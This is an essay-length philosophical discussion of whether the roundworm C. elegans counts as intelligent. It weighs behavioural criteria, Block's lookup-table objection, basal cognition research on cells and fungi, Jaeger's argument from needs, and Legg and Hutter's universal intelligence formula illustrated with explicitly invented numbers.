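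The worm also does well on adaptivity. Besides the conditioning experiments with salts and smells, *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans* describes a 2005 experiment in a tiny maze with eight arms. Worms that had been exposed to harmful bacteria learned within a few hours to avoid their smell, and became more attracted to the smell of familiar harmless ones. This is better evidence than most laboratory training, because a worm living in a rotting apple has to tell harmful bacteria from harmless ones.

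It is less clear how dependably the worm learns. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, worms that had been starved for about an hour in the presence of butanone moved away from it in the first trial and in six repeats. In the next seven trials, the results ranged from reduced attraction to increased attraction. Changing the agar, the experimenter and the stock of worms did not restore the original result. Many other laboratories have trained worms successfully, so the learning is probably real. But if some unnoticed detail of the laboratory can prevent it, the worm adapts less often than the published successes suggest.

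The worm also fails to adapt in some situations where one might expect it to. Millet and colleagues found that worms that had left a patch of hard-to-eat elongated bacteria went back into it as readily as into a patch of normal bacteria. Within the 15 minutes of filming, the worms showed no sign of having learned that the patch was poor.

Even reliable learning would be weak evidence of intelligence by itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of fish pain, describes experiments in which researchers cut rodents' spinal cords off from their brains, then shocked a foot whenever the leg was down. The cord learned to keep the leg up, and it then learned faster with the other leg. Hardly anyone would call a severed spinal cord intelligent, so a good case for the worm's intelligence has to rest mainly on generality and flexibility.

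### Generality and flexibility

According to *The Intersection of Aging, Longevity Pathways, and Learning and Memory*, the worm responds to temperature, gentle and harsh touch, oxygen, carbon dioxide, the concentration of the fluid around it, tastes and smells. It also finds mates, times its egg-laying and, as a larva, can go dormant when food runs out. It therefore handles a wide variety of circumstances for an animal with 302 neurons.

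However, the worm deals with most of these circumstances by changing how fast it crawls and how often it reverses or turns. An observer could call this one task, moving from worse conditions to better ones, or could count feeding, escape and mating as separate tasks. Coelho Mollo accepts that nobody can say precisely which circumstances count as different, so his account doesn't settle which way of counting is right.

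Coelho Mollo suggests that Deep Blue, which plays chess, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, make rational choices without being intelligent, because they are rational only within one narrow domain. By this standard, the worm is more general than AlphaGo because it does more kinds of thing, even though AlphaGo plays Go better than the best human players and the worm isn't outstanding at anything.

A sceptic could reply that the worm has only a set of separate responses. A house with a thermostat, a smoke alarm and an automatic porch light responds suitably to cold, fire and visitors, but nobody thinks the house is intelligent. This is a good objection to using generality alone. However, the worm's responses affect one another, whereas the thermostat and smoke alarm work independently. *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans* describes worms that stayed on food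 despite a weak repellent beside it, and whether they stayed depended on the repellent's concentration.

Such trade-offs are also evidence of flexibility, as is the worm's response to thin food. When Haley and colleagues gave worms patches of medium density, the worms made an average of about 5 to 19 exploratory visits, depending on the density, before they settled down to eat. Many rejected ten or more patches before accepting one of exactly the same density. Rejecting such patches at first and accepting them later makes sense, at least if richer food might be nearby.

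The worm's flexibility in new circumstances is much harder to establish. Laboratory worms left elongated bacteria sooner, which was a suitable response, although worms in the wild presumably never meet such bacteria. But a worm that leaves whenever food comes in slowly would do this without treating the situation as new, just as a thermostat copes with record-breaking cold. A better test is a situation in which the animal's usual response is wrong.

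*Nematophagous fungus Arthrobotrys oligospora mimics olfactory cues of sex and food* (Hsueh, Gronquist and colleagues, 2017) describes a fungus that eats nematodes and lures them with smells resembling those of food and sex. A worm can die by responding to these smells as it normally would. This is only weak evidence that the worm's behaviour is inflexible, because fish, which have far larger brains, also bite at lures. A more useful test would be whether a worm that escaped the fungus would avoid the smell next time.

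A worm can at least acquire a new response. Pribic, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Two Opposing Responses*, taught worms to stand still by pairing a vibration that drives them backwards with blue light that drives them forwards. But Coelho Mollo requires a change to be appropriate as well as new, and it isn't clear what a worm gains by standing still. The two opposite movements may simply have cancelled out.

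*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* offers a stricter standard, distinguishing learning that changes the form or timing of an inborn response, as in the severed spinal cord, from learning an arbitrary response outside the animal's evolved repertoire, such as a rat pressing a lever for food. Millet and colleagues say that learned responses like lever pressing are not feasible in the worm.

That may be partly a limit of its body, since it has no limbs. A fairer test would reward a movement that the worm can make but has no natural reason to, such as bending three times towards its back. The maze experiments come closest, but worms turn towards food all the time, so even a learned turn looks more like an adjusted old response than a new one.

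### Is a little intelligence worth the name?

The worm has clear goals, learns from experience and copes with a fair range of familiar problems, but there is little evidence that it can solve unfamiliar ones. Whether this makes it intelligent depends on whether intelligence requires a minimum level of ability.

The liberal view sets none, while the conservative view sets one, though it may be vague. Coelho Mollo defends the conservative view, and his argument runs as follows:

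1. Researchers use "cognition" broadly. It covers perception, memory and many kinds of learning, including automatic and inborn processes, and it may turn out to apply to plants and bacteria.
2. If all these systems have at least a little intelligence, then calling one of them intelligent adds almost nothing to calling it cognitive.
3. A scientific term should do some work of its own.
4. Researchers should therefore keep "intelligent" for systems above a threshold, and set that threshold wherever it is most useful.

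This does not rule out simple organisms in advance. Coelho Mollo regards it as an empirical question whether bacteria or plants behave in the required way often enough, and the same would be true of the worm.

A liberal can reply that a property everything has is still useful if things have it to different degrees. Bricks and feathers all have mass, and we use the word "mass" to say that one thing has more than another. In the same way, we would learn something from being told that a honeybee is more intelligent than a worm, even if both were intelligent. The liberal also doesn't have to defend a cut-off with the worm just on one side and a slightly less capable nematode just on the other.

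Coelho Mollo answers that a liberal who then marks the important differences between systems has only restated the conservative view in other words. If she says that the worm has "basic" intelligence and a crow has "advanced" intelligence, she has drawn the same line that a conservative draws between "cognitive" and "intelligent".

This argument works against a liberal who sorts animals into grades, but it is weaker against one who only ranks them, because ranking doesn't require drawing a line. If the two views differ only in wording, that gives no more reason to adopt the conservative's words than the liberal's.

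The liberal has a different problem, which is that the four features, unlike measurements of mass, may not produce a single ranking. The severed spinal cord transfers what it has learned from one leg to the other, but it does very little else. The worm does far more, but nobody has shown that it can transfer learning in this way. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much each feature counts, and Coelho Mollo's account doesn't weight them.

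For a conservative, the worm is a borderline case. It probably falls below any threshold that requires an animal to solve problems for which its inherited responses are wrong, until someone shows that it can. But the threshold depends on what is useful, so conservatives with different purposes could reasonably disagree about where to set it. A biologist comparing species of nematode might set it low enough to include some of them, while a psychologist comparing crows with apes would have no reason to.

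### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a well-known objection to any purely behavioural definition, whether liberal or conservative. His main target was the idea, inspired by the Turing test, that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent. In the test, the judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

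Block imagined a machine that replies sensibly by looking up its replies. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever joke it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

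The argument also applies to behaviour other than conversation. Block pointed out that by listing sensor readings instead of sentences, programmers could build a robot that acted like a person in every situation. They could build an imitation worm the same way.

The table for even a very crude worm would be enormous. Suppose it has ten sensors, each either on or off. They can form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns at any moment. Because the right response may depend on everything that has happened so far, the table needs a separate entry for every possible history. After 100 time steps, the number of histories is

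(2<sup>10</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>301</sup>

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if each entry took up only one atom, they would run out after 26 steps. The real worm has about 60 sensory neurons, according to *Multisensory Integration in Caenorhabditis elegans in Comparison to Mammals*. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 100 steps would allow 2<sup>6000</sup> histories.

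Block knew his machine was far too big to build, and he estimated the number of conversations at about 10<sup>1500</sup>. He thought its size didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A definition of "bachelor" that included a married man would be a bad definition even if the man were imaginary.

Coelho Mollo replies that he is offering a working test for real systems and realistic future ones, not making a claim of that kind. Such a test can be useful even if it fails in contrived cases. A shopkeeper can sensibly rely on a test for forged banknotes even if a forger with unlimited time and money could beat it. Shieber (2015), in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, strengthens this reply by arguing that physical limits would stop a memorising machine from passing a Turing test longer than a few seconds.

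Block had anticipated that somebody might defend a behavioural notion of intelligence because it helps research, but he wrote that nobody had given any reason to think it would. Coelho Mollo gives a reason, which is that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could use a shared notion to connect their work. It is not yet clear whether they will. So Block's argument succeeds against the claim that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways, but it doesn't show that behaviour is a bad guide to intelligence in practice.

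Others have tried to defend the stronger claim. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that an intelligent system must also avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

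Behaviour can also mislead in cases that could actually happen. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. He seems brilliant but is only relaying their moves. Coelho Mollo's features deal with this case quite well. The trick stops working if one opponent goes home or somebody suggests playing draughts, so a tester who looked for generality and flexibility would soon discover it.

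Simple animals raise a harder problem, because a table that imitates one may be small enough to build. Suppose the crude worm has ten on-off memory cells as well as its ten sensors. The table then needs one entry for each combination of sensor readings and memory settings, instead of one for every history. That makes 2<sup>20</sup> entries, or about a million, each giving the next movement and the new memory settings. A cheap computer chip could hold such a table. Ten cells are probably too few for the real worm, which has several memories that fade at different speeds, but nobody has shown that the table it would need is too big to build.

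Coelho Mollo's reply therefore protects his account better for people than for worms. If a small table did everything the worm does, he would have to say either that the table was as intelligent as the worm or that neither was intelligent. The second answer seems better, and he could give it without looking inside either, because the size of the smallest table that could imitate an animal depends only on the animal's behaviour. If a small table were enough, the worm's behaviour would be less general and flexible than it appears.

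## Criteria drawn from biology: survival, self-maintenance and cells without neurons

If a chip copied the worm's every movement from a stored table, a wrong entry would do the chip no harm, whereas the worm starves if its movements don't take it to food. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference matters more than anything in the behaviour itself. They start from what an organism has to do to stay alive, and treat cognition as one of those functions, like digestion or respiration.

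Pamela Lyon, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, is one of the main advocates of this approach. She extends a standard definition by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who describes cognition as the mechanisms by which animals take in, process, store and act on information. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) adds the purpose of that information. She defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism gets to know its surroundings, evaluates what it finds there and deals with it to meet its needs. The most basic needs are to survive, to grow or thrive, and to reproduce.

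A phone takes in, stores and acts on information, so Shettleworth's definition excludes it only by specifying "animals". Lyon's definition covers every kind of organism but still excludes the phone, because a phone has no needs. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, accept that this makes all life cognitive, which includes the worm and the bacteria it eats.

### A toolkit of capacities

Basal cognition is the research programme that looks for cognition in simple organisms, including those without neurons. It got its name after a workshop in Austria in 2018, and Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin set out its aims in *Reframing cognition* (2021). Lyon and Cheng describe it as a method, not a special kind of cognition. Researchers find the simplest organism that has a given capacity, work out how the capacity works in that organism, and test whether the same principles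 hold in more complex organisms.

To make this manageable, they divide cognition into a "toolkit" of capacities that they can study more or less separately. The toolkit includes the eight in this table, which Lyon defined in 2015 from work on bacteria.

| Capacity | In the worm | In *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing what matters in the surroundings | Smells, salts, touch, temperature, oxygen | Sugars, amino acids, oxygen, temperature |
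| Valence, or valuing what it senses in relation to its own state | A hungry worm tolerates a repellent pheromone mixed with food | Its response to gradients depends partly on its energy supply |
| Behaviour | Crawls, turns, feeds, lays eggs | Swims in runs and tumbles |
| Memory | Minutes to a lifetime | A few seconds |
| Learning from experience | Avoids a smell it has met together with acid | Adjusts to a steady concentration |
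| Anticipation | Backs away from a smell that has come before harmful light | Responds to warmth as if oxygen were about to run short |
| Decision making, or combining signals | Stays on food despite a weak repellent, but not a strong one | Combines signals from several types of receptor |
| Communication | Releases pheromones that affect other worms | Responds to the presence of other bacteria |

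The worm has all eight, as we would expect of an animal, because the list was drawn up from bacteria. The differences within a row are more informative. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* describes how *E. coli*'s gene activity changes in almost the same way when the temperature rises as when oxygen falls, probably because the warm gut of a mammal has little oxygen. That connection evolved over many generations, and a single bacterium can't unlearn it. A worm can learn to connect a smell with harmful light in one short session, even if no earlier worm ever encountered the two together.

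Lyon contrasts a broad, biological reading of each capacity with a narrow one based on human beings. On the broad reading, memory is keeping information for any length of time, and learning is any change in behaviour due to experience. The narrow reading requires memory to outlast the stimulus and limits learning to classical conditioning or changing the rules that govern one's behaviour. The worm meets the narrow standard for memory and can at least be classically conditioned. It fails the narrow standard for communication, which requires symbols and grammar, and nobody has shown that it plans. This mixed result is more useful than eight passes because it places the worm somewhere between a bacterium and a person.

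Lyon defines cognition, so someone who uses the word "intelligence" narrowly can accept her whole definition. Calvo and Baluška (2015), in *Conditions for minimal intelligence across eukaryota*, use a similar list as marks of "minimal intelligence", which they think the worm has. But they add that researchers must rule out hard-wired instinct as a full explanation of a response before calling it intelligent. The worm's learned avoidance of a smell it used to like meets this condition, but its retreat from a touch doesn't meet it on its own.

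### Minimal compared with what?

Many researchers who study bacteria or worms say that these organisms have "minimal cognition". Lyon (2020), in *Of what is “minimal cognition” the half-baked version?*, objects that the phrase implies a full version, which those who use it never specify. She argues that researchers elsewhere in the life sciences mostly reserve such qualifiers for functions that are impaired or still evolving. They may say that a patient with damaged lungs has reduced respiration, but they don't say that a healthy worm has minimal respiration because it lacks lungs and absorbs oxygen through its skin. Lyon thinks the same reasoning applies to cognition, and that every living thing has it because staying alive requires it.

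Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, keeps the phrase "minimal cognition" and compares it with "minimal cell", the term synthetic biologists use for a complete cell with just enough parts to live. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, avoid the phrase, partly because they doubt that any living thing performs cognitive functions in a minimal way. A single bacterium, for example, has an estimated 8,000 receptors for detecting chemicals and two feedback loops that work at different speeds.

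Lyon is right that the phrase can make a healthy organism sound defective. Her comparison with respiration is weaker, because biologists agree about what respiration does and have found the same central chemical reaction throughout life, but, as she admits, they have no such agreement about cognition. We also learn little about intelligence from the comparison, since the worm could have complete cognition and very little intelligence, just as a tortoise has complete locomotion and is still slow.

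### What the worm's neurons are for

To stay alive, a worm has to keep taking in food, replacing its proteins and repairing its cells, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. In *Using neurons to maintain autonomy*, Bechtel and Bich (2023) call a system that keeps itself going in this way autonomous, and they ask what the worm's neurons contribute.

Their answer is control, meaning that something has to make the gut digest and the muscles pull at the right time. In a single cell, chemical signals provide most of this control. The worm has 959 cells and no bloodstream to carry chemicals quickly through its body, so it relies mainly on neurons, which make up nearly a third of its cells.

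Bechtel and Bich distinguish two kinds of neural control by their speed. Fast signals at synapses produce particular movements, with slower neuromodulators "setting the agenda" for them according to the condition of the whole animal. Only 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release serotonin, dopamine, octopamine or tyramine, but 251 have receptors for them. A few cells that detect that food has run out, for example, can therefore change how most of the nervous system handles its next input.

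The worm uses both kinds of control when it retreats from a touch. A fast chain of signals runs from touch neurons to muscles, while the RIM neurons stop the head from swinging and suppress forward crawling. The RIM neurons also release tyramine, which acts through a slower receptor and restrains the muscles on one side of the body for several seconds. This lets the worm bend until its head reaches its tail, and it then crawls off in the opposite direction. The manoeuvre takes about ten seconds, much longer than a fast signal lasts.

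This account adds to the case against comparing the worm to a house with a thermostat and a smoke alarm, because all the worm's responses serve one body, which bears the consequences of every mistake. Bechtel and Bich also conclude that the worm does this without a central controller, so the lack of one is no reason to deny that its behaviour is coordinated.

Control that serves self-maintenance need not be intelligent. Hormones keep the salt in human blood within narrow limits, but people don't call that intelligence. The worm also doesn't always maintain itself. When food runs out, it may keep its eggs inside its body, where they can hatch, and the larvae then eat their mother. Lyon's definition accounts for this better than one based on self-maintenance alone, because it includes reproduction among an organism's needs.

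### Bacteria, slime moulds and the evidence for learning

Single cells maintain themselves too, so a definition of intelligence based on self-maintenance is hard to restrict to animals with neurons. *Grounding cognition* describes this self-maintenance in *E. coli*. Receptors control the tail-like flagella that move the cell, and the food it reaches supplies the energy and materials to build both the receptors and the flagella.

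*On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* defines cognition as a further layer of self-maintenance, in which patterns of neural activity that link sensing to movement keep one another stable over an animal's lifetime. This definition excludes bacteria and other organisms without neurons. But Lyon argues that even in people, cognition is hard to separate from the body's other upkeep, since the immune system takes part in normal memory and learning. A good reason for requiring neurons would have to be something that they allow an organism to do.

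One possible criterion is the ability to combine signals. *Cell consciousness*, a 2024 critique, objects that bacteria often turn a stimulus into a change in gene activity by a simple two-step reaction, and that most of these pathways work independently, with no shared decision process. That is a fair reason not to call every bacterial response cognitive, but it doesn't exclude all bacteria, because *E. coli* does combine signals when it follows a gradient. *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium with more complex behaviour, hunts in groups, and at other times its cells gather into structures called fruiting bodies. Lyon thinks its behaviour is arguably more complex than that of some worms with simple nervous systems.

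Associative learning is a better candidate, because it lets an organism respond to signals that evolution has not prepared it for. *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the experiments on invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. It found growing evidence of associative learning in many groups of invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in plants, paramecia or slime moulds, although researchers had been testing paramecia and amoebae for more than a century.

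In one experiment, the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum* came to avoid a vibration that experimenters had paired with an electric shock. But a shocked organism may become jumpy and react to everything, and *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that the experiment did not rule this out. A proper control would give other paramecia just as many shocks and vibrations, but never close together. If they avoided the vibration too, the avoidance would not show that paramecia had learned to associate it with the shock.

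In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) want to reopen the question of whether single cells can learn. They revisit experiments from the 1950s in which Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into dishes of *Paramecium aurelia*. Afterwards, more of the cells gathered at a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left behind in the water could have attracted them. Gershman and colleagues argue that recent discoveries make these criticisms look weaker. This is a good reason to repeat Gelber's experiments with modern controls, which a new reading of the old results can't replace.

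*Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* also reports that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, normally moves towards warmth up to 30°C but came to prefer cooler places after training with food. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* goes further, saying there is ample evidence of associative learning in bacteria, protists, fungi and plants, which contradicts Loy and colleagues. The disagreement seems to be largely about how strict the controls must be, and psychologists who study learning have good reasons to be strict. The worm experiments that looked convincing did so because of their controls.

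Everyone in this dispute can accept that single cells habituate. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of work on *Physarum*, describes how the slime mould stops avoiding bitter quinine after repeated contact with it but still avoids caffeine, so it has not just become less sensitive to everything. The learned response persists when the cell fuses with another. When the trumpet-shaped cell *Stentor roeselii* is repeatedly irritated, it tries a series of increasingly effective ways to avoid the irritant, until it lets go of its surface and swims away. Herbert Spencer Jennings reported this in 1902, and another team replicated it in 2019 with plastic beads in a toxic solution. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, cautions that *Stentor* meets nothing like those beads in its natural pond, so it is unclear what the sequence is for.

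If intelligence requires associative learning, then on present evidence the worm qualifies and single cells do not, or at least have not been shown to. One sound experiment on paramecia could change that. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, could be used to test more directly what neurons add, because it can survive in the laboratory after losing all of them. Normal *Hydra* habituates, but as of 2023 nobody had published a test of whether nerve-free *Hydra* can learn anything.

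### One word for many lineages

Scientists can often describe a bacterium and a rat with the same mathematical model, such as a controller that compares the present state with a desired one and corrects the difference. The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects that the model leaves out how the two organisms are related by descent, and how the bacterium's behaviour relates to what psychologists originally meant by "cognition". This problem would remain even if paramecia turned out to learn. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) report her objection and try to answer it in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*.

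The word "memory" could cover abilities that evolved separately, as "wing" does for bats and birds. In *E. coli* it refers to chemical changes in receptors that last for seconds, and in the worm it may refer to a lasting change in how a neuron responds to a smell. If the two evolved separately, findings about one may not apply to the other, just as a biologist who has dissected a bird can't assume that a bat's wing is built in the same way.

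Shared chemistry doesn't settle whether worms and plants are intelligent. Calvo and Baluška point out that worms, fruit fly larvae and plant roots all escape from light. Light makes both worms and roots produce hydrogen peroxide within moments, and the hydrogen peroxide stops worms from feeding. Worms and plants may have inherited this response from a distant ancestor, or each lineage may have put the same molecule to its own use.

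Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims answer with an analogy from developmental biology. The biologist Ernst Mayr once wrote that looking for matching genes was futile except in very close relatives. But in the 1980s, researchers found that the *Hox* genes, which help to lay out a fruit fly's body from front to back, exist in many other groups of animals. Anyone who had ruled out the search would have missed them. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims argue that biologists should likewise look for shared mechanisms of memory and learning before deciding that there are none.

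There is also much to support the critics. After finding the *Hox* genes, biologists still had to explain why animals with such similar genes look so different, and finding the same ion channels in bacterial colonies and brains would leave a similar question about memory. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn against assuming from the outset that all life is cognitive. If it were, cognition would have begun with life, and everything since would be elaboration. They would settle the question with experiments on particular capacities.

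Their reply justifies the research, but it doesn't fully answer Figdor. It is legitimate to use one word for things that do the same job, as we do with "wing". But it is a mistake to show that a bacterium has memory in the broad sense and then credit it with something that belongs only to the narrow sense. There is less room for this mistake with the worm, because its neurons share an ancestry with ours and it passes several of the tests that psychologists designed for rats and dogs.

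Another critic, Fred Adams, would exclude bacteria because they lack the right kind of representations. His criterion concerns inner workings rather than descent or survival.

### Fungi, oil droplets and sorted lists

Šekrst offers four criteria for cognition that make no mention of neurons or representations:

- The system uses feedback from its earlier actions to adjust what it does.
- It actively keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to continue existing.
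- Its past encounters with its surroundings change its present behaviour.
- It changes over several timescales, in ways that prepare it for what may come.

She argues that fungi meet all four. A fungus grows as a network of fine threads, which tend to grow back in the direction where they earlier found food, even after an experimenter has moved them. Fungi that have survived a stress cope better with it later, and the effect lasts through several cell divisions.

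The worm meets the criteria too. Since Šekrst uses "intelligence" and "cognition" interchangeably, both the worm and the fungus are intelligent in her sense. She excludes a branch bent by past winds because the bend does nothing to regulate the tree's future. Human skin is harder to exclude. It darkens in response to sun damage, partly quickly and partly over days, and the tan protects it against later sun. Šekrst could reasonably say that the criteria apply to whole organisms and not to their parts, but then whether something is intelligent would depend largely on whether it is an organism, and less on the four criteria.

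Chemists can make oil droplets that propel themselves through water, follow chemical gradients and avoid obstacles, which raises the same problem outside biology. McGivern (2020), in *Active materials*, questions the usual assumption that only living things can have minimal cognition. He argues that if such materials are useful as minimal models of cognition, they have to count as instances of it. Brancazio and Meyer disagree. They find that neither the droplets' organisation nor their behaviour shows the essential features of cognition, and they think a model can be useful without being an example of what it models. For example, a droplet can show how little is needed to follow a gradient.

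*Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* (2012) describes computer models of reacting chemicals that evolved the ability to associate one stimulus with another. Levin's group has since reported similar conditioning in models of real gene networks. But each of the 2012 networks could link only two stimuli that its "genes" had specified in advance. An organism built this way would probably need a separate pathway for every association. Ten possible cues and five possible outcomes would require 50 pathways that don't interfere with one another. Neurons avoid much of this problem because every synapse can use the same machinery to strengthen the link between whichever two cells it joins. If there is a principled reason to draw a line near the worm, it may be this difference in the range of things an organism can learn, rather than whether it can learn at all.

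The simplest case so far involves no chemistry. In 2024 Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin published *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a study of the simple procedures that computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. Usually one program moves all the numbers, but in this study each number followed its own copy of the rule and moved itself. Some numbers were "frozen", or unable to move properly, yet the lists still ended up fairly well sorted. Sometimes a list became less ordered before it became more ordered, and under some of the rules this happened more when more numbers were frozen. The researchers compared this to delaying gratification. When they mixed numbers that followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster for a while, although the code contained no instruction to do so.

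These effects are real, but an ordinary sorting rule can appear to go backwards without any ability to wait for a reward. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3, and measure order by counting how many of the three neighbouring pairs are the right way round. Two are, 2–4 and 1–3. The rule swaps 4 and 1, which are the wrong way round, and the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, with only one pair right. Two more swaps produce 1, 2, 3, 4, raising the score to two and then three. If we instead count every pair in the list that is out of order, the total falls with each swap, from three to zero, so the apparent sacrifice comes from the choice of measure. A temporary drop is therefore weak evidence by itself that a procedure can wait for a reward, though this doesn't explain why frozen numbers made the effect more common.

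The clustering is even weaker evidence. Large nuts rise to the top of a shaken box of muesli without anyone designing them to. An unplanned result counts as a competence only if it helps to achieve something, and clustering did not help to sort the list.

Levin would resist drawing a line anywhere between thinking animals and single cells. In *Bioelectric networks*, he points out that every person began as a single egg cell and became a thinking adult by continuous steps. He is right that thought didn't appear at a single moment, but it doesn't follow that the egg could think a little. Children also learn to read gradually, and a newborn can't read at all. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose replacing the boundary with a measure of how efficiently a system searches for solutions, which they apply to single cells as well as complex organisms.

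### Having needs of one's own

Those who start from biology have a simpler reason for excluding the sorted list. An organism that fails to find food dies, so some outcomes are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else wants, while a list is not harmed by staying unsorted.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger has turned this difference into an argument about computer programs, most directly in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, which he first released in 2023. In outline, it runs as follows:

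1. A living thing makes and repairs the parts of which it consists, and it must keep doing so to exist.
2. It therefore has goals that come from its own organisation.
3. A program does not make or maintain the computer it runs on, and people outside it supply both its goals and the setting in which it pursues them.
4. A true agent acts for goals of its own, so a program is not one.

Another difference, according to Jaeger, is that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware, whereas an organism has no such division. Bechtel and Bich similarly argue that the worm's neurons are bound up with the chemistry they control in a way that an electronic computer is not. Jaeger also argues that programs work in a "small world" of well-defined problems, while organisms live in a large one, where they first have to find out what matters.

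The obvious reply is that this builds life into the definition. If an agent must by definition make its own body, then no ordinary program is an agent, but we have learned nothing about what programs can do. Similarly, defining flying as moving through the air on living wings would exclude aeroplanes without changing what they can do.

Some biological definitions are more open to this reply than others. Keijzer ties cognition to the ways living systems maintain their metabolism, so a machine without a metabolism can't have cognition, however it behaves. Bourgine and Stewart's definition, quoted in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires only that what a system senses should trigger actions that keep it within the limits of its survival. The definition doesn't mention life, and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs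 low comes close to meeting it. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), likewise held that an adaptive system need not be alive. It has to keep certain essential variables within bounds and reorganise itself when it fails to do so. Šekrst thinks this already provides the inner purpose that critics found missing from cybernetics.

Jaeger's supporters can say that the vacuum cleaner only seems to have a need, since a machine with a dead battery sits undamaged until somebody charges it. The contrast with the worm is less sharp than it first appears, because laboratories routinely freeze worms, keep them for years and thaw them alive, and a frozen worm isn't maintaining itself either. Once thawed, though, the worm goes back to rebuilding its own parts, which a recharged vacuum cleaner does not do.

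They can also deny that the argument is only about words. Jaeger claims that an organism can pick out what is relevant in a confusing world because it has needs, which make some things matter to it, and that a program without needs will be limited to problems that others have defined. Unlike a definition, this claim can be tested. If a program without needs coped well with badly defined problems, that would be evidence that the ability doesn't depend on having needs. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, give another reason to be cautious about saying what machines can never do. Cells cope with new circumstances in ways that seem quite unlike a machine's, yet they do it through ordinary physical and chemical events.

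The argument from needs is best understood as being about whose goals a system pursues. It has force on that subject, and it identifies something the worm has and a chess program lacks. It is much less informative about how well either of them pursues a goal. A patient kept alive by a machine after her heart and lungs have stopped does far less to maintain herself than a healthy worm does, but she is no less intelligent than before. Similarly, a robot that built its own parts from scrap and broke down unless it kept finding more would have needs in something like Jaeger's sense, but a chess program installed in it would play no better than on an ordinary computer.

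## Numerical measures of intelligence, applied to the worm

Several researchers have proposed numerical measures of how well an agent reaches its goals, whether or not those goals are its own. Such measures would be especially useful to people who hold the liberal view, since they want to rank the worm against a bacterium or a honeybee without drawing a line between them. This section applies three of these measures to the worm. None of their inventors scored the worm, so the examples use invented numbers to show how each formula behaves, not to estimate how well real worms do.

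### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that they amount to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this as a formula for any agent, animal or machine.

In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. For a worm in a gradient, the observation could be whether a smell is getting stronger, the actions could be crawling on or turning, and the reward could be food. The agent's universal intelligence is

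Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*H*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and Σ<sub>μ</sub> means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *H*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Legg and Hutter write this as *K*, the letter that Chis-Ciure and Levin use for search efficiency.
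- 2<sup>−*H*(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

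Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. A worm-like reflex does very well in the simplest environment and badly in the other two, while a general learner does fairly well in all three.

| Environment (invented) | Weight | Reflex | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | 0.231 | 0.221 |

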